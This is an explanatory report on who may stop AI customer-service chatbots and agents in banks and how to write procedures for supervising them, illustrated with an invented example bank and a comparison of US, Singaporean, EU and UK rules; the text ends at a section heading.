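# Authority to stop AI customer-service systems in banks, and the written procedures for supervising them

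## Stop-authority, written procedures and the AI systems that answer bank customers

Many banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) to answer customers in their apps, on their websites and over the phone. Some also let it act on accounts, for instance by freezing a lost card. These systems sometimes make serious errors, meaning answers or actions that could make a customer lose money or a legal right, such as a wrong fee or a missed fraud report. Because one system serves every customer at once, a single fault can recur in hundreds of conversations before anyone at the bank notices. Banks therefore need to decide in advance who may switch the system off and how staff should supervise it.

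Stop-authority is the recognised power of a named person or role to halt an automated system, or part of it, without first asking permission. It is separate from the kill switch, which is the technical control that carries out a stop. US bank examiners now ask about kill switches. A head of customer service may have stop-authority but need an engineer, who has no such authority, to operate the switch. A full stop withdraws the whole AI service from customers, while a partial stop switches off one topic, action, channel or customer group and leaves the rest running.

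A standard operating procedure, or procedure for short, is an approved written set of steps for a recurring task. It has a version number, so staff can check that their copy is current, and a procedure owner, the named person accountable for keeping it correct and up to date. Supervising an AI system involves many recurring tasks, such as reading samples of conversations, updating the documents that the AI draws on and, more rarely, stopping the system.

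### Why authority and procedure need each other

The example bank and its figures are invented. Customers contact it 1,200 times an hour over a ten-hour day, and the AI handles every contact first. It resolves 720 an hour and passes the other 480 to staff. The bank has 55 customer-service staff who can each handle 10 contacts an hour, so together they can take 70 more an hour than they normally receive.

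| Example bank | Per hour | Per ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts, all met first by the AI | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| Contacts the AI resolves | 720 | 7,200 |
| Contacts the AI hands to staff | 480 | 4,800 |
| Staff capacity (55 people, 10 contacts an hour each) | 550 | 5,500 |

Suppose a team leader at the bank sees the AI quoting last year's fee for transfers abroad. She has stop-authority, but the bank has no written procedure for using it. She doesn't know whether the control removes one topic or the whole service, what will happen to a customer who is halfway through a payment, or whom she has to tell. She and the team leader on the next shift will each improvise a different response. She could also make things worse, since a full stop sends all 1,200 contacts an hour to staff who can take 550. She needs a written description of the safe state, in which no transaction is half done and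 every customer has a way forward, and of the fallback, the arrangement that serves customers while the AI is off.

In another case, the bank has an excellent procedure but the team leader has no authority to stop the AI. Her first step is to get approval from a director, who is in a meeting until half past eleven. During the half-hour wait, the AI resolves another 360 contacts. If one in twenty concerns a transfer abroad, 18 more customers get the wrong fee while the team leader watches. The procedure may even make a careful employee wait longer, because it requires her to wait.

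A trigger is a condition, written into the procedures in advance, that permits or requires a stop. It connects the procedures to stop-authority by letting the team leader recognise a situation her authority was meant for. No list of triggers will be complete, so her authority has to cover some situations that the procedures don't list.

### The path of a customer's message

To supervise or stop such a system, staff need to know roughly what its parts are. Suppose a customer writes, "I've lost my card, please block it."

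The message arrives through a channel such as the app, the website or a phone line. Voice usually takes extra steps because the system converts speech to text, processes the text and converts the reply back to speech. The Dutch bank ING is testing models in Spain and Germany that skip the conversion, according to Computer Weekly's *How ING reaps benefits of centralising AI*. ING also builds most of its AI on one central platform, which makes monitoring easier, but a fault in a shared part could appear in several places at once.

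Next, the bank checks who is writing, which is necessary for blocking a card but not for answering a question about opening hours. DBS (2026), a Singaporean bank, lets its AI assistants act only after the customer logs in, and only on that customer's instructions.

The system then retrieves material relevant to the request from the bank's documents (fee tables, terms, help pages) and the customer's records. A bank can't rely on a model's general training for this month's fees. The team leader's problem might also begin at this step. If last year's fee table is still in the document store, the answer will be wrong even if the rest of the system works perfectly.

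The reply comes from a language model, a program that predicts, piece by piece, what text should come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Banks often get the model from an outside supplier. Starling Bank's *Starling launches UK's first Agentic AI financial assistant* (2026) names Google's Gemini, and NatWest Group uses OpenAI's models for its newest assistant. A bank that uses a supplier's model can disconnect it or change the input it receives, but depends on the supplier to change the model itself.

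Output filters check the draft before the customer sees it. iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance* reported that Commonwealth Bank of Australia has an internal "guardrails" service for its customer chatbot, Ceba. A filter can catch a forbidden topic or a leaked account number fairly reliably, but it will have more trouble with an out-of-date fee that looks normal.

To block the card, the AI needs a tool, which is a software connection that lets it look up or change something in the bank's systems. A model may call a tool and read the result before it writes its reply. Backbase, a Dutch supplier of banking software, sells a product that lets the bank choose the tools, the permitted actions and the points where a person must approve. The customer has to confirm consequential requests (The Paypers' *Backbase rolls out Conversational Banking* gives the supplier's account).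 Bank of America's assistant, Erica, connects to 110 systems, according to American Banker's *'The data has to be perfect'*.

If the AI can't finish the job, it hands the conversation to a member of staff. A good handoff preserves the work already done. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* describes how the customer's login stays valid and the employee receives the transcript, so the customer doesn't have to start again.

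The last item is the logs, which record what the customer wrote and what the system retrieved, answered and did. The bank relies mainly on them to find out which customers a fault affected. Most of the 18 people with the wrong transfer fee, for example, will not know that anything went wrong.

### Rule-based chatbots, generative assistants and agents

Rule-based chatbots follow decision trees or look for keywords and return preset replies, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, published in 2023 by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Erica belongs in this category, although its language processing is more elaborate than keyword matching. It uses no large language model and matches each request to one of more than 700 "intents", the bank's word for curated answers or workflows, so staff have approved every answer in advance. Rule-based chatbots typically fail by not understanding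 the customer. The CFPB warned that they may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses certain words, and it quoted customers who were stuck in loops and couldn't reach a person.

A generative assistant uses a language model to write a new reply each time, and in its simplest form it only answers questions. Companion, which Commonwealth Bank began testing in May, is of this kind (CommBank, 2026). It can work out whether a customer could afford the repayments on a house, but it makes no decisions for customers and gives no financial advice on regulated products. Such an assistant can handle questions nobody foresaw, but it can also give answers that nobody at the bank has approved and that may be false.

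At high volume, even a low error rate produces many errors. Hari Gopalkrishnan, Bank of America's technology chief, told American Banker that even models that avoid invented statements 98% of the time were not good enough for a bank. If 2% of the conversations the AI resolves at the example bank contained an error, that would be about 14 an hour, or 144 a day. These figures are only an illustration, because retrieval and filters change the rate, newer models may do better, and many errors would be trivial.

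An AI agent takes actions as well as writing answers. The assistant that Lloyds Banking Group described in late 2025 breaks a customer's request about a payment into parts, plans the steps and executes the transaction, according to Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025). If an agent makes a mistake, correcting the record may not be enough, because somebody also has to reverse what it did. Stopping an agent can also interrupt a task partway through.

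Real products don't fit neatly into these groups. Erica is rule-based, yet a customer can ask it to send Jorge $20 for lunch, and it will find Jorge in the contact list, fill in the payment and ask for confirmation. By contrast, NatWest calls its new spending assistant "agentic", but the use it describes is answering questions about recent spending. DBS likewise calls its corporate assistant, DBS Joy, "fully agentic", but its examples are look-ups, such as whether a payment went through. The label is of little use to someone who may have to stop the system. A list of the tools the system can call, marking those that change something, would be far more informative.

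### How far banks had gone by late 2026

Nearly all large banks use older chatbots. All ten of the largest US commercial banks had one by 2023, and the CFPB estimated that 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Bank of America's Erica had 20.6 million users in 2025, who used it nearly 700 million times, according to the bank's *BofA AI and Digital Innovations Fuel 30 Billion Client Interactions* (2026).

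Banks now also use generative assistants in everyday service. ING has them in several countries, where they automate 75% of customer queries. NatWest's assistant, Cora, handled 12.9 million retail conversations in 2025, and the number of "customer journeys" (types of request) that run on generative AI rose from four to 21 that year, according to NatWest Group's *Succeeding with customers through tech, data and AI*. Cora therefore seems to combine older scripted parts with generative ones. DBS has added generative AI to digibot, its assistant for individuals, which is available to about nine million customers in Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan.

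DBS also says that digibot resolved nine in ten queries in the first half of 2026 without a follow-up call. Customers who give up or believe a wrong answer also don't call, so a system can have a high resolution rate and still make a fair number of serious errors.

Banks released AI agents to customers during 2026, mostly with modest powers. Starling Bank launched one in March for personal customers who opt in. It sets up savings goals, bill payments and automatic transfers between a customer's own pots of money. A version for business customers followed in August (Starling Bank, *Starling launches agentic AI assistant for business*, 2026). In April, Revolut began rolling out an assistant in Britain that can freeze a lost card and set card controls (Revolut, 2026). DBS planned to let its assistant, digibot, block and replace cards in the last quarter of the year. Computer Weekly's *Lloyds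 Bank staff have taken 400,000 AI courses since January* reports that 500,000 Bank of Scotland customers use Lloyds' financial assistant.

Most of these actions are easy to undo. A customer can unfreeze a card or move savings back, but may be unable to recover a payment to somebody else. The announcements also cover what is available more than how much customers use it. Bhavi Mehta of the consultancy Bain said in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* that AI was still experimental at most financial firms, which had introduced it "in very narrow areas".

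Customers have begun to use their own AI agents, which a bank can block but cannot shut down, because they run on someone else's computers. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said that they do not let outside AI agents operate inside customer accounts, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. JPMorgan plans its own customer-facing agents, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026), and it would have full control over those.

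### Handoffs, stops and the people in or on the loop

A handoff transfers one conversation from the AI to an employee, while the AI continues to serve everyone else. The example bank has 480 handoffs every hour. A stop withdraws the AI, or some part of it, from all the customers it would have served. The two are easy to confuse because a person takes over from the AI in both cases. The difference matters most when something is going wrong. If the AI quotes the wrong transfer fee and hands off the conversation, the employee can correct the error for that customer in a minute, but the AI will quote the same fee to the next one. A smooth handoff can therefore hide the fault unless the employee also reports it.

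Banks' use of the term "human in the loop" adds to the confusion. ING's head of advanced analytics strategy told Computer Weekly that customers can ask for a real person at any point in a chat, and the article treats this as a "human in the loop". In the stricter sense, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. Bank of America's call-centre tool, EricaAssist, comes close to that. According to Bank of America (2026), it summarises the customer's problem and recommends next steps to more than 18,000 service representatives. The representative decides what to do with the advice.

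Human-on-the-loop means a system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the European Banking Authority, told The Business Times that banks must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". Otaegui was speaking of identity checks and fraud detection, which banks can already automate to a high degree, but banks also have to choose how much human oversight to keep in customer service.

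The volume of conversations largely determines whether a bank puts people in the loop or on it. If the example bank wanted a person to approve every conversation that the AI resolves, and each approval took one minute, the approvals would take 720 minutes of work an hour, or 12 people working full-time. The bank's spare capacity of 70 contacts an hour is the time of seven people. One minute is probably too low, since most conversations contain several replies. So a bank of this kind will have people on the loop for most of its traffic and will have enough staff to put them in the loop only for a few consequential actions. The people on the loop need stop-authority, or at least immediate access to someone who has it, because by the time they see a bad answer, a customer has already read it.

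Asking customers to confirm an action helps them catch errors they can see, such as a payment going to the wrong person. It doesn't replace stop-authority or written procedures, because customers can't tell when the fee on the screen is last year's.

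## What regulators ask of a bank, and which of it is binding

The United States, Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom all expect banks to keep control of their AI, but none has a binding rule that settles who may switch off an ordinary customer-service chatbot. The closest is the "stop" button requirement in the EU's AI Act, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and most service chatbots are not.

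The documents that apply to a bank differ in how binding they are. If a bank breaks a statute or a regulator's rule, the regulator can fine it, and customers can sometimes sue. Guidance describes what a supervisor regards as good practice. A bank commits no offence by departing from it, though the supervisor may think worse of the bank. An examiners' guide is even less binding, because a regulator writes it for its own staff. General law still applies, so a bank that misleads a customer about a fee is responsible whether an employee or an AI wrote the sentence.

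### United States

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their fifteen-year-old guidance on model risk. Model risk is the risk that a bank harms itself or its customers by relying on a faulty or misused model. The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

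The guidance excludes generative assistants because they are too new, and its definition of a model also leaves out software that simply follows fixed rules, such as a keyword chatbot. In customer service, it perhaps covers only the language-matching part of a system such as Erica. Even there it has little force, since it sets no enforceable standards and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to comply. The agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about AI, including the kinds they had left out.

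The OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tolomia (2026) in Quartz in June. Their questions include whether the bank has kill switches and who may step in when a system goes wrong. At the time of the report, the agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not told banks to adopt any particular practice. The report relies on three people with knowledge of the examinations, so it is evidence of what examiners do, not a published policy. Examiners can still learn about a bank from inconsistent answers about who may stop its chatbot, whether or not they have a rule to cite.

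In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, said that a bank needs a rehearsed plan that sets out who has the authority to stop an AI system, what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who notifies the regulator and the customer.

#### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC published a much fuller guide for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), on 4 November 2026. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, and the term covers everything the government used to call AI, including ordinary chatbots.

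The framework, OCC (2026), groups sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. For the example bank's wrong transfer fee, an examiner might ask whether the bank meant the AI to quote fees at all (purpose) and what a wrong one costs the customer (risk). The examiner would also look at the safeguards that should have caught the error (control), who was watching and who is accountable (oversight), how the bank contains the fault while still serving customers (resilience), and the evidence that the other arrangements work (assurance).

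The framework is fairly specific about documents. Before a system goes live, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what the system is for, what it is not for, who may use it, which data it can reach and what actions it can take. It may also record the circumstances that trigger human review or suspension, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, contain it, suspend the system, keep serving customers and recover.

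The OCC is concerned with more than outages. As National Law Review explains, an AI system can take harmful actions while running normally in the technical sense. In the case of the wrong transfer fee, the app is up and replies quickly, so no alarm designed for breakdowns would go off. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the controls the OCC mentions for agents, including kill switches, circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs), limits on how fast an agent can act, and fallbacks that the bank has tested.

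The passages on human oversight come closest to addressing the authority to stop an AI system. The OCC describes people on the loop as having both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A reviewer needs enough expertise, information and time to reject, change or halt the system's actions. In National Law Review's paraphrase, approval that amounts to clicking a button "will not necessarily provide meaningful oversight". This does not ban such approvals, but it gives an examiner a reason to check how long each one takes. If the example bank's seven spare staff had to approve everything the AI resolves, each would have 35 seconds per conversation, hardly enough to read it and check a fee table.

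#### Four tiers, and where a chatbot falls

The framework also includes an illustrative scheme that sorts uses of AI into four tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors the scheme uses: the consequences of a decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability (whether the bank can trace an output to a reason) and provenance (where the system came from).

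According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), "agent-initiated customer communications" are in Tier 2, the second-highest tier. Tier 1, the critical tier, includes real-time credit decisions. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data.

"Agent-initiated" is ambiguous. It clearly covers an AI that writes to customers unprompted about an overdue payment, but arguably not a chatbot that only replies to them. A wrong reply can still do as much harm as a wrong letter. A bank would gain little from proving that its chatbot falls outside the term, because the OCC attaches no fixed set of controls to any tier. The bank would learn more by scoring the chatbot honestly on the seven factors.

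A system's tier can also change while the model stays the same. If the example bank gives its AI a tool for sending payments to other people, the AI's errors become expensive and hard to reverse. The OCC says that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff to draft documents. So a bank should reconsider who can stop the system when it connects a new tool, even if the model hasn't changed.

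#### How much of this binds a US bank

Almost none of the OCC framework's language is mandatory. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. It sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework covers national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). In September 2026, state supervisors issued a separate framework for their own examiners.

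Law firms nevertheless advise banks to prepare for the questions. This seems sensible because the OCC can already examine a bank's operational risk and compliance with consumer law, and the framework gives its examiners a better idea of where to look.

The binding requirements come from older laws. Federal law prohibits unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and the OCC singles out false AI statements about fees, rates, account status and policies as a risk in customer service. A bank must also investigate, normally within ten business days, when a customer reports an error in an electronic transfer. A chatbot's failure to recognise the report is unlikely to excuse the bank. These laws contain no rules about kill switches, but a bank would find it hard to defend its conduct if it knew its AI was quoting the wrong fee and had no way to stop it.

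Neither the April guidance nor the November framework gives customers a right to reach a person, since neither creates enforceable duties.

### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

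The first date applies to oversight and risk management systems, and the second to controls over an AI system's life cycle and the institution's capability to run them, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. In practice, a bank should know by October 2027 what AI it has and how risky each use is. Its inventory should record each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Testing, monitoring and human control fall under the second date.

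The controls that matter most for stopping a system come last in the guidelines' timetable. It is reasonable to list systems first, since a bank can't control what it doesn't know it has. But if DBS keeps to its plan for digibot, an agent will have been blocking customers' cards for nearly two years by the guidelines' date for human control. Singapore's existing rules on technology risk apply in the meantime.

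MAS addresses stopping an AI service most directly when it discusses suppliers. A bank remains accountable for AI that a third party built or runs, and if it can't reduce the risk to a level its board accepts, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. Managers would make that decision over days or weeks, whereas a team leader might switch off a single topic at once. The bank needs a fallback for both. MAS also expects institutions to look at contingency plans for unexpected behaviour before they adopt a supplier's tool.

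Basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for a bank's low-risk uses of AI, such as proofreading e-mails or summarising internal meetings. A customer chatbot is unlikely to qualify for this lighter treatment if poor performance could materially harm customers.

The position on AI agents is less settled. In July 2026, MAS proposed safeguards that could subject agents to more checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance institutions need.

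MAS guidelines are not law. A bank that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty for that alone, but MAS can consider the departure when it assesses the bank's overall risk. Because the bank depends on MAS for its licence, the guidelines have much more force than a US document that examiners may consult. The four key expectations that MAS announced do not include a customer's right to speak to a person.

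### European Union

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies without any national law to put it into effect. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems and are divided between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A bank that buys a system is normally a deployer, while one that builds its own can be both.

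Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider of a high-risk system must let people understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that cuts the power halfway through a payment would not meet the safe-state requirement.

Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The bank must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which it can do as part of the records that financial law already requires. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

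Together, the two articles come closer than any of the American or Singaporean documents to legally requiring that someone have the authority to stop the system. Under them, the provider supplies the control and the bank gives someone the power to use it. But the duty to suspend has a high threshold, which a wrong transfer fee would probably not meet.

#### Whether a service chatbot is high-risk

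The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and two are plainly financial: assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not include customer service, so an assistant that explains fees, finds a transaction or blocks a lost card is not high-risk for doing so, however many customers it serves.

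New functions can turn an assistant into a system that assesses creditworthiness. If the example bank let its AI judge whether a customer qualifies for a loan, that function would probably be a creditworthiness assessment, but a calculator that shows the monthly repayment on a given sum would not be. A tool like Commonwealth Bank's Companion, which works out whether a customer could afford a house, would be harder to classify if a bank offered it in the EU. Its classification would depend on whether the result only informed the customer or affected the bank's decision to lend.

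Annex III also covers systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice. A phone assistant that detects anger in a caller's voice to decide when to pass the call to a person could therefore be high-risk, even though it would not be without that feature. Checking that a caller is who they claim to be does not count as high-risk biometric identification.

Articles 14 and 26 are a useful model for ordinary customer service, but they aren't binding there. They don't yet apply to Annex III uses either, because the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

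Article 50 of the Act does apply to ordinary chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This may help customers decide when to ask for a person, but it doesn't entitle them to one.

#### The right to a person, and the rules on resilience

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers conclude at a distance. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, a consumer is entitled to human intervention on request before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. The person who responds must use the same language as the firm's pre-contract information. Member states had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026. Because a directive works through national law, the exact wording a bank must follow depends on the country. Some products have their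 own EU rules on explanations.

Under the directive, someone opening a savings account through the example bank's chatbot could insist on speaking to a person, but an existing customer asking about a transfer fee would have to show a justified case, a term the directive does not define. A separate right, in Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, lets people obtain human intervention when a firm makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. That right would matter more for a refused loan than for a wrong answer about fees.

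Customers who have a legal right to deal with a person keep that right when a bank turns off its AI completely. If the example bank did this, those customers would join the same queue as everyone else, so the bank would need a way to identify them.

EU banks must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers a bank's information technology in general, including service chatbots, whether or not they are high-risk. The bank must document how it manages technology risk, have plans for response and recovery, and test them at least once a year. For services that support critical or important functions, it also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. It must report major incidents under DORA's own rules. DORA makes the bank's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk, but doesn't require the bank to name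 an employee who may stop a chatbot.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. It planned further work with supervisors for 2026 and 2027. Alain Otaegui's remark about keeping people on the loop indicates how the EBA is thinking, but it has no legal force.

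### United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Most of the binding requirements on banks' use of AI come from two sets of rules that were not written with AI in mind.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime has applied to banks since 7 March 2016. The regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can take action against that manager personally. In larger banks, the chief operations function is usually responsible for technology.

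The regime therefore makes it difficult for a bank to say that nobody in particular was responsible for its chatbot, but it doesn't settle who may stop the chatbot. The accountable executive is likely to be a director, who may be in a meeting when the chatbot needs to be stopped, and would be wise to delegate the power to someone who is watching the conversations. A written delegation, with a procedure and records of its use, would also be good evidence that the executive took reasonable steps.

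The Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought into force on 31 July 2023 for products on sale, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. One of its rules is that a firm must avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Whether the harm from the wrong transfer fee was foreseeable is debatable until the example bank's team leader notices the error. After that, the bank has little room to argue, and if it makes her wait for permission, it is allowing harm that it knows about.

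The duty requires firms to give customers support that meets their needs, without unreasonable barriers, and to pay attention to customers in vulnerable circumstances. It does not give every customer a right to deal with a person, but if a chatbot kept sending a bereaved customer through the same steps without resolving the problem, the firm would plainly have failed to support them. Firms must also monitor customers' outcomes, and the board must review a report on them at least once a year.

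The FCA said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on these existing frameworks. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI, including AI that acts for customers, might change retail financial services in the longer term.

### Principles or prescriptive rules

Most of the regulators have chosen broad principles over detailed instructions, and the choice has critics.

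The usual defence is that the technology changes faster than rules can. The OCC calls its framework a living document and expects to revise it. Banks also differ, and a Federal Reserve speech on AI argued that smaller banks, which have fewer resources, need the flexibility to fit AI to their own structure and business. The industry largely agrees. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, argued that outdated supervision was delaying useful AI and asked for a "calibrated" approach, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. It mainly criticised the 2011 model-risk guidance, which the agencies have since withdrawn. In Singapore, respondents to the MAS consultation also strongly supported principles proportionate to risk.

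A detailed rule can also produce the wrong behaviour. If a regulator required human approval of every AI answer, the example bank could comply by giving seven people 35 seconds per conversation. The records would show that a person had approved every answer, but the wrong fee would still reach customers.

Critics object that principles leave the hard questions to the people with the least time to answer them. A commentary in American Banker criticized the April guidance for not settling who governs AI agents, which leaves every department to work it out. It proposed testing whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without making a phone call first. In Britain, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers to potentially serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish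 guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers are accountable for.

The Federal Reserve speech gave priority to problems that cause banks to fail. That is a defensible aim for a bank supervisor, but a wrong transfer fee affecting eighteen customers will not cause a bank to fail. Without a specific rule, faults this small may get attention only after customers complain.

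The two approaches overlap more than the argument suggests. Conventus Law, writing about the MAS draft of November 2025, called it less prescriptive than the AI Act but expected its detailed controls to require major work from banks. The AI Act has the most exact wording on stopping a system, but that wording applies only to a list of uses, which doesn't include a chatbot that answers thousands of customers a day. The OCC's approach would easily cover that chatbot because it starts from consequences, but the OCC can't enforce it as a standard.

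Binding rules seem most justified for the few duties that don't depend on the technology. Any bank that puts an AI in front of customers could name the people who may stop it, write down how they do so and test the arrangement, and these duties would still apply when the model changes. The number of wrong answers that should trigger a stop and the topics that need human approval depend much more on the bank and the system, so a regulator that set them for every bank would probably get them wrong.

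### The regimes compared

The dates are those from which each regime applies, or on which regulators issued it if it has no separate starting date.

| Regime | Authority to stop | Documents | Customer's access to a human | Binding? | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | Nothing for generative AI or agents | Nothing for generative AI or agents | No right | No | 17 April 2026 |
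| US routine examinations | Questions about kill switches and who may intervene | Written and oral answers to examiners | No right | No practices mandated | Reuters report, June 2026 |
| OCC framework | Overseers able to halt the system; tested suspension | Purpose, limits, conditions for suspension, fallback | No right | No; a guide for examiners | 4 November 2026 |
| Singapore, MAS guidelines | Human oversight; consider suspending risky third-party AI | Inventory, accountable people, risk assessments, policies | Not among the four key expectations | Not law, but can affect MAS's view of the bank | 7 October 2027 (oversight, risk systems); 7 October 2028 (controls, capability) |
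| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Stop" button or similar; overseers with authority; duty to suspend | Logs for at least six months | No general right | Yes, for high-risk systems; most service chatbots fall outside | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing | Nothing specific to stopping | Must be able to tell that it is an AI | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Nothing | Information and explanations before the contract | Yes before the contract; afterwards in justified cases | Yes, through national law | 19 June 2026 |
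| EU DORA | No named person; response and recovery plans | Technology-risk framework, yearly tests, exit plans | No right | Yes | 17 January 2025 |
| UK senior managers regime | Accountable executive, who can delegate | Statements of responsibilities and a map of them | No right | Yes | 7 March 2016 |
| UK Consumer Duty | Implied by the duty to avoid foreseeable harm | Monitoring of outcomes, yearly board report | Support that meets customers' needs; no universal right | Yes | 31 July 2023 for products on sale |

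## Deciding what can be stopped and building the controls

A bank can stop one part of its AI only if engineers have built that part so that it can be turned off separately. If the example bank has a single switch, the team leader who sees last year's transfer fee must either let customers keep seeing it or turn the AI off for all of them. Before the bank can give her a more limited control, it has to know what its AI does.

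### Listing and ranking what the AI does

An inventory of AI systems is standard advice. The law firm Skadden recommends a central one in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), its guide to draft practices from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Besides listing systems and their owners, a bank planning for a stop needs to record what the AI may say, read and do in each use case, and how far each action can be reversed.

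For lost cards, the example bank's entry might allow the AI to explain how blocking works, read the customer's list of cards and freeze one of them. The customer can undo a freeze in the app. The entry would rule out cancelling a card, because a cancelled card never works again.

A system's inventory entry should be based on the permissions it actually has, since a tool that engineers connected for a trial and then forgot still works. Duffus and May (2026) write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that many banks can't produce a current inventory ranked by risk. They give no figure, and they work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, so this is a practitioner's impression more than a finding.

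Another useful column lists what customers lose while the use case is off. If the AI can't explain fees, customers have to look them up in a table, but if it can't freeze cards, a customer whose wallet has just disappeared may lose money. The bank should therefore have another way to freeze cards before it builds a switch to turn off card freezing by the AI.

Regulators suggest various factors for ranking the entries. The OCC bases its tiers on seven. MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), which announced the draft guidelines, listed impact, complexity and the bank's reliance on the system. The Straits Times reported that the final version includes the consequences of poor performance and the system's autonomy. Consequence, autonomy and reversibility are probably enough for deciding which entries need their own stop. Complexity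 mostly affects how likely a fault is, and the bank needs the stop even if a fault is unlikely.

The example bank scores each of the three from 1 to 3:

- Consequence: 1 for an inconvenience, 2 for a loss the bank can make good, 3 for a large loss or the loss of a legal right.
- Autonomy: 1 if an employee approves the output, 2 if the customer confirms it, 3 if nobody checks it before it takes effect.
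- Reversibility: 1 if the customer can undo the result, 2 if the bank can undo it with some work, 3 if nobody can be sure of undoing it.

Multiplying the scores gives a rough order. Freezing the wrong card scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. A wrong answer about fees scores 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, because the bank has to trace the customers before it can refund them. A payment to another person scores 3 × 2 × 3 = 18. Taking fraud reports by phone scores highest, at 27, although the AI only recognises the report and passes it on. If it treats the report as a general question, nobody catches the mistake, and the money may be gone by the time the customer rings again.

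Multiplying the scores can rank a high-risk use case too low. If employees approved every payment, the autonomy score would fall to 1 and the total to 9, below the total for fee questions. But employees may approve payments in a hurry, and the payments would be as irreversible as before. A use case that scores 3 for both consequence and reversibility should therefore stay in the top group whatever its total.

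### From one answer to the whole service

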